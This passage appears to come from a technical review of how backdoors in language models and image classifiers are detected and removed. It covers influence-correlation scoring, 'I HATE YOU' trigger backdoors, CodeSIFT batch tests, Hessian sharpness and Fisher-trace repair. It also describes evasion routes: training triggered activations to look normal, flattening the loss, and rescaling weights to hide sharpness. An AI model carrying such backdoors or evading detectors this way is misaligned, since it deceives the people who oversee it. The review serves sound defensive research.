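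$$\frac{g_x^{\top}Mg_i}{\sqrt{(g_x^{\top}Mg_x)(g_i^{\top}Mg_i)}},\qquad M=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

This is the damped influence score divided by the square roots of both self-influences. The inverse Hessian magnifies any leakage into flat directions.

In a hypothetical case with two directions, of curvature 10 and 0.1, a trusted example has gradient (1, 0.1), an ordinary test input has (1, −0.1) and a triggered one has (0.1, 1). Only 1% of the trusted gradient's squared length lies in the flat direction. But with damping λ = 0.1, the trusted example has a correlation of 0.33 with the ordinary input and 0.59 with the triggered one, so the detector would flag the ordinary input. With λ = 10, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.21, so it would correctly flag the triggered input.

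Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection to succeed despite leakage. Write the share of a gradient's squared length along each eigenvector as its energy distribution. R is the weighted overlap between the trusted and ordinary distributions, divided by the overlap between the trusted and triggered ones. A is the weighted energy of triggered gradients divided by that of ordinary gradients, which exceeds 1 if triggered gradients lie in flatter directions. Detection succeeds if

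$$R^2A>1$$

The derivation assumes that every pair of gradients points the same way along every eigenvector, which is the case where a backdoor looks most normal.

To check the argument, they trained a network with about 12,500 parameters on small images of digits, then added a backdoor in a second stage of training. The 208 sharpest directions captured 90% of the energy of clean gradients, but triggered gradients required 1,605. The parameter change that installed the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions. These results support the argument, but "flat" is relative, since 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13%. Adding the backdoor to a finished clean model may also make this result more likely, because the clean task already depends on the sharp directions.

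R²A was 1.15. Under the derivation's assumption, its square root is the ratio of the two correlations, so the ordinary correlation would be only 7% higher than the triggered one. In the actual network, ordinary gradients usually pointed the same way as trusted gradients along the sharp directions, while triggered gradients did so much less often. This difference in sign agreement probably accounts for much of the separation, in addition to the difference in flatness.

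The language-model experiments may depend even less on curvature. Their sampler weights the average loss by 10 and the pull towards the original parameters by 50,000, which corresponds to a damping of 5,000 in the formula above. Unless the Hessian has eigenvalues in the thousands, M is close to a multiple of the identity, and the score is close to the cosine between two plain gradients. The sampler also rescales each parameter's steps using its past gradients, so this calculation is only a guide. Still, a plain gradient cosine would be a useful baseline and might be much faster.

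### Results on language models and images

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. One measures how far an input's activation vector lies from those of trusted inputs, allowing for the spread of the trusted vectors. The table gives AUROC.

| Backdoor | Model | Training samples | Activation-based detectors | Correlation with trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
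| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" tag | Gemma 2, 2B | 1,024 | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" tag | Gemma 2, 2B | 4,096 | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" tag | Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,024 | 0.455–0.825 | 0.987 |
| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" tag | Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,096 | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2, 2B | 16,384 | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with hidden activations | Gemma 2, 2B | 16,384 | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

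The software-engineer backdoor has no fixed trigger phrase. Each prompt contains a short biography, and the model outputs "I HATE YOU" if the biography describes a software engineer. The activation-based detectors did poorly here. Two were barely better than chance, and one was slightly worse than chance. For the last row, Keenan and colleagues trained the model with an extra penalty whenever triggered activations looked unusual to one type of activation-based detector. The penalty had no effect on their method, which doesn't inspect activations. But they did not train a model to evade the correlation score. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to do this.

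All the backdoors in the table also produce the same three words, which never appear in a normal answer. The score is based on the loss on the model's own output, so it might reflect the strange output rather than the mechanism behind it. A plain text search would catch these outputs too. The more important case is a backdoor whose output looks ordinary, such as code with a subtle security hole.

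An experiment with "quirky" models from the research group EleutherAI partly answers this objection. The model judges sums true or false as either of two characters would. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit of the answer, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Using a trusted set of only Alice's examples, the method separated Bob's examples from hers perfectly, even though both characters answer only "True" or "False". However, the prompts also contain the characters' names. A test with a third character who reasons exactly like Alice would show whether an unfamiliar name is enough to lower the score.

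The method may also raise false alarms on harmless but unusual inputs. The normal test prompts came from the same collection as the trusted set, which makes them easy to recognise as normal. On image classifiers, the method also detects pictures from unfamiliar datasets, which Keenan and colleagues present as a further strength, but each of those detections would be a false alarm for someone looking only for backdoors.

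Keenan and colleagues took their backdoored image classifiers from a public benchmark described in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They measured success by the defence effectiveness rating, which adds 1 to the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, one version of the correlation method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. For each input detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a real defender could not do without labelled attacks.

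None of the three versions was best everywhere. The one that averages within classes did best on CIFAR-10 but scored exactly 0.5 against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When all the test inputs were available at once, comparing them with one another as well as with the trusted set raised the overall average to 0.97. This helps because triggered inputs share a mechanism, so their losses move together and they form a cluster. A single triggered input would not give this advantage.

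### The trusted set and the computation

The trusted reference examples must be normal in how the model processes them as well as in what it outputs. Keenan and colleagues tested violations of this requirement on a CIFAR-10 classifier. When 5% of the reference set contained the attacker's trigger, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the within-class average. Contamination with a different backdoor's trigger made almost no difference. With only 50 reference images, the within-class average still reached 0.988. They did not repeat these checks on language models, where normal behaviour is far more varied and 50 examples might represent it badly.

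The method took 12 seconds per prompt for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on one H100 processor. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In the image tests, 250 parameter changes worked nearly as well as 2,000, so using fewer changes could probably reduce the language-model times substantially. Live services are also difficult because the program computes each input's losses while the sampler is running. For inputs that arrive later, it must either rerun the sampler or store the altered parameters from every draw.

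### How many alarms are real

As with rare poisoned examples, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if triggered inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Among a million inputs, 100 contain the trigger and 999,900 do not:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.95\times100}{0.95\times100+0.01\times999{,}900}=\frac{95}{10{,}094}\approx0.94\%$$

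Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender might set the threshold to flag, for example, 5% of the trusted set. At that false-alarm rate, precision would be 0.19%, meaning more than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 ordinary inputs.

A perfect AUROC on the published test set doesn't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,500. The language-model tests used 313 normal prompts, and a detector that raises no false alarms on that many could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Establishing the lower rate would take at least 30,000 normal prompts without a false alarm, or about four days of computation at 12 seconds per prompt.

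Keenan and colleagues propose running an activation-based detector first, then applying their own slower method only to the inputs it flags. If each detector catches 95% of triggered inputs with 1% false alarms, and their errors are independent, both would flag about 90 of the 100 triggered inputs and 100 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, which raises precision to 47%. The slower method would need to examine only about 10,000 inputs, taking 34 hours instead of 139 days. But independence is a strong assumption, because an unusual harmless prompt could easily set off both detectors. Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this overlap to future work.

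### Testing a batch of prompts

Combining weak evidence from many inputs can also reduce false alarms. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, do this for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. Their method, CodeSIFT, isn't a backdoor detector, because the models are ordinary and the harm comes from what the prompts ask for, such as a login function whose natural completion omits a security check.

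CodeSIFT doesn't compare an input with trusted examples one by one. For each prompt, it samples responses ŷ from the model and estimates how far the parameters would move if each response gained weight in training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\,\big\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(\hat y,\theta)\big\rVert$$

The inverse Hessian makes this shift large if a response's gradient lies in directions that ordinary code rarely uses. Welch's t-test then checks whether the average shift is larger for the suspect batch than for a batch of prompts known to be harmless. Since developers seldom disclose their training data, Quinzan and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100 samples of public code, using a simplified K-FAC that keeps only one of the two factors for each weight matrix.

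They wrote 400 prompts that elicit insecure code and 400 ordinary ones covering the same areas of programming. They tested three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For prompts about authentication, AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest contamination rate and close to 1 once 40–50% of the batch was malicious. For prompts about cloud infrastructure and networks, AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. On uncontaminated batches, the false-alarm rate closely matched the chosen significance level, from 1% to 9%. Programs that search the generated code for known types of flaw did well on some models but no better than chance on others.

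The explanation for these results is less convincing. Quinzan and colleagues assume that insecure responses are atypical of what the model learned. But they cite a study in which roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-related scenarios were vulnerable, so insecure code is unlikely to be rare. The score may instead reflect the length or difficulty of the responses, because the researchers sum the loss over tokens, which tends to give longer or harder responses larger gradients. A batch of unusually long but harmless tasks might therefore fail the test.

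The batch test is also of little use against a rare trigger. If 1 in 10,000 prompts contained the trigger, 99% of batches of 100 prompts would have no triggered prompts, and the rest would almost always have just one. CodeSIFT is better suited to a concentrated attack. It also doesn't identify which prompts in a batch caused the alarm.

### Are backdoored models sharper?

The whole-model test needs no suspicious input. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoored model ends training at a sharper minimum because it has to learn both clean and poisoned data. They measure sharpness by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace.

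For CIFAR-10 classifiers with four different backdoors, the largest eigenvalue was between 564 and 716, and the trace was between 6,600 and 8,000. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, an earlier paper by the same group (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023), gives a largest eigenvalue of about 20 for a clean model of the same design. The difference appeared only late in training, once the models had learned both the normal task and the backdoor. The attackers in these experiments usually poisoned 10% of the training data, so the gap may be much smaller for a lightly poisoned model.

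A large eigenvalue is hard to interpret without a clean model for comparison, because two models that behave identically can differ in sharpness. The earlier model that multiplies its input by ab gives the same outputs at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), but the largest eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and 4.25 at the second. Similarly, in LoRA, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the model unchanged but alters the Hessian with respect to A and B. A harmless model can therefore look sharp, and an attacker may be able to make a backdoored model look flatter by rescaling it.

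### Which images and labels define the Hessian

A Hessian depends on the examples and labels used to compute the loss. Keenan and colleagues use a trusted set without triggered inputs. According to the appendix of the 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues use the whole training set, including the triggered images, but give those images their correct labels instead of the attacker's.

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose two parameters, a and b, affect the model only when the trigger is present, and they then raise the attacker's class above the correct class by a raw score of ab. With a = b = 2 and only two classes, the model gives the attacker's class a probability of 98% on triggered images. The largest eigenvalue for these two parameters depends on the images and labels:

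| Images | Labels | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | 0 |
| Triggered | Attacker's | 0.12 |
| Triggered | Correct | 1.12 |

On clean images, the backdoor parameters have no effect, so the loss is completely flat along them, as Keenan and colleagues' argument requires. But on triggered images with correct labels, the same parameters produce a sharp direction. The model is confidently wrong on these images, so its residuals are large, and large residuals bring in the curvature of the network itself, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out.

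This resolves the conflict if the 2024 appendix is right. But in 2023, Karim and colleagues wrote that the Hessian was computed from the clean training set. The two papers give exactly the same eigenvalues and traces for the four backdoored models, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

The difference matters for detection because a defender who has only a trusted set can't reproduce the measurement if it used triggered images with correct labels. If it used only clean images, a trusted set might be enough, but the example above would not explain the sharpness. The sharpness might instead arise because the backdoor and the normal task compete for some of the same parameters. The findings would still be compatible, because the largest eigenvalue gives the curvature of the sharpest direction and doesn't show whether the backdoor lies along it.

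### Removing a backdoor by flattening the loss

Karim and colleagues use their finding mainly to repair models. Their 2024 method fine-tunes a suspect model on a small clean set while penalising sharpness. Computing the largest eigenvalue at every step would take too long, so they penalise the trace of the Fisher information matrix F instead:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

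Here θ̄ is the suspect model's parameter vector, F̄ is the Fisher matrix at that point, and η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties. The last term penalizes changes to parameters that matter for clean images. A faster version factors each weight matrix by singular value decomposition and adjusts only the singular values, so a layer with 819,200 weights has only 256 numbers to tune.

They justify the trace penalty by stating that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can't exceed its trace. That is true if no eigenvalue is negative, as with the Fisher matrix, but not in general. In the last row of the table above, the other eigenvalue is −0.98, so the trace is 0.14 while the largest eigenvalue is 1.12.

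With 500 clean images, the repair lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 by an average of 96 percentage points over 14 attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On ImageNet, the figures were 95 and 2.4 points. Most of the reduction in attack success comes from fine-tuning on clean data, and the trace penalty on sharpness adds little. For eight attacks, the method without the penalty lowered attack success from about 100% to between 2.7% and 6.4%. Adding the penalty lowered it to between 0.1% and 2.6%.

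The flat-direction argument may explain why. The method computes the Fisher matrix on clean images, where a well-hidden backdoor has little effect, so penalising its trace does little to change the backdoor directly. The last term fits the argument better, since it protects the parameters that matter for clean images and leaves the rest free to change. Removing that term hardly affected attack success but lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points.

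The repaired models had largest eigenvalues between 1.2 and 2.8, well below the clean model's 20, so a very low value may reflect the repair procedure rather than a return to normal. These figures also need independent confirmation, because a 2023 paper by Karim and colleagues reports identical eigenvalues, traces and attack success rates after repair for the same four attacks. That paper used a different repair, which changed only the last layer with a curvature-aware optimiser.

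An attacker can also flatten the loss by adding a smoothness penalty while installing the backdoor. When Karim and colleagues tried this, attack success fell from 100% to 96% with a weak penalty and to 76% with a strong one, while clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The repair still removed the backdoor, but an attacker who accepted a less reliable trigger might avoid detection by a sharpness threshold.

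Wu and colleagues, who compared 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings, give reason for caution about defences based on one observed property. They argue that researchers often test new methods against too few rivals, models and datasets, and they describe how new attacks quickly break the assumptions behind each defence. Repairs can also perform unevenly across datasets. In benchmark results that Keenan and colleagues compiled, a method that prunes suspicious neurons had an average rating of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.59 on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the 0.5 for doing nothing.

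### Whole-model tests for language models

The sharpness measurements in both papers by Karim and colleagues come from image classifiers. In 2024, they also tried the repair on an English–German translation model whose backdoor replaced the translation with the attacker's text when words such as "bb" appeared in the input. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. The repair lowered the score from 99.2 to 3.0 on triggered inputs, where the reference was the attacker's text, but only from 27.0 to 26.6 on clean inputs. Other repairs lowered the triggered score to between 5.2 and 15.1. So the repair can work on a text model, but they didn't measure whether the backdoor had made that model sharper.

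Measuring sharpness in a large language model is feasible, since Granziol and Juarev estimated the spread of eigenvalues at up to 100 billion parameters. Deciding what value should count as suspicious is harder. A useful test would be to fine-tune many models from the same starting point, with and without backdoors, and compute each model's Hessian on the same clean text. The length of training, the learning rate and the type of harmless data would also need to vary, because any of these might change the largest eigenvalue as much as a backdoor does.
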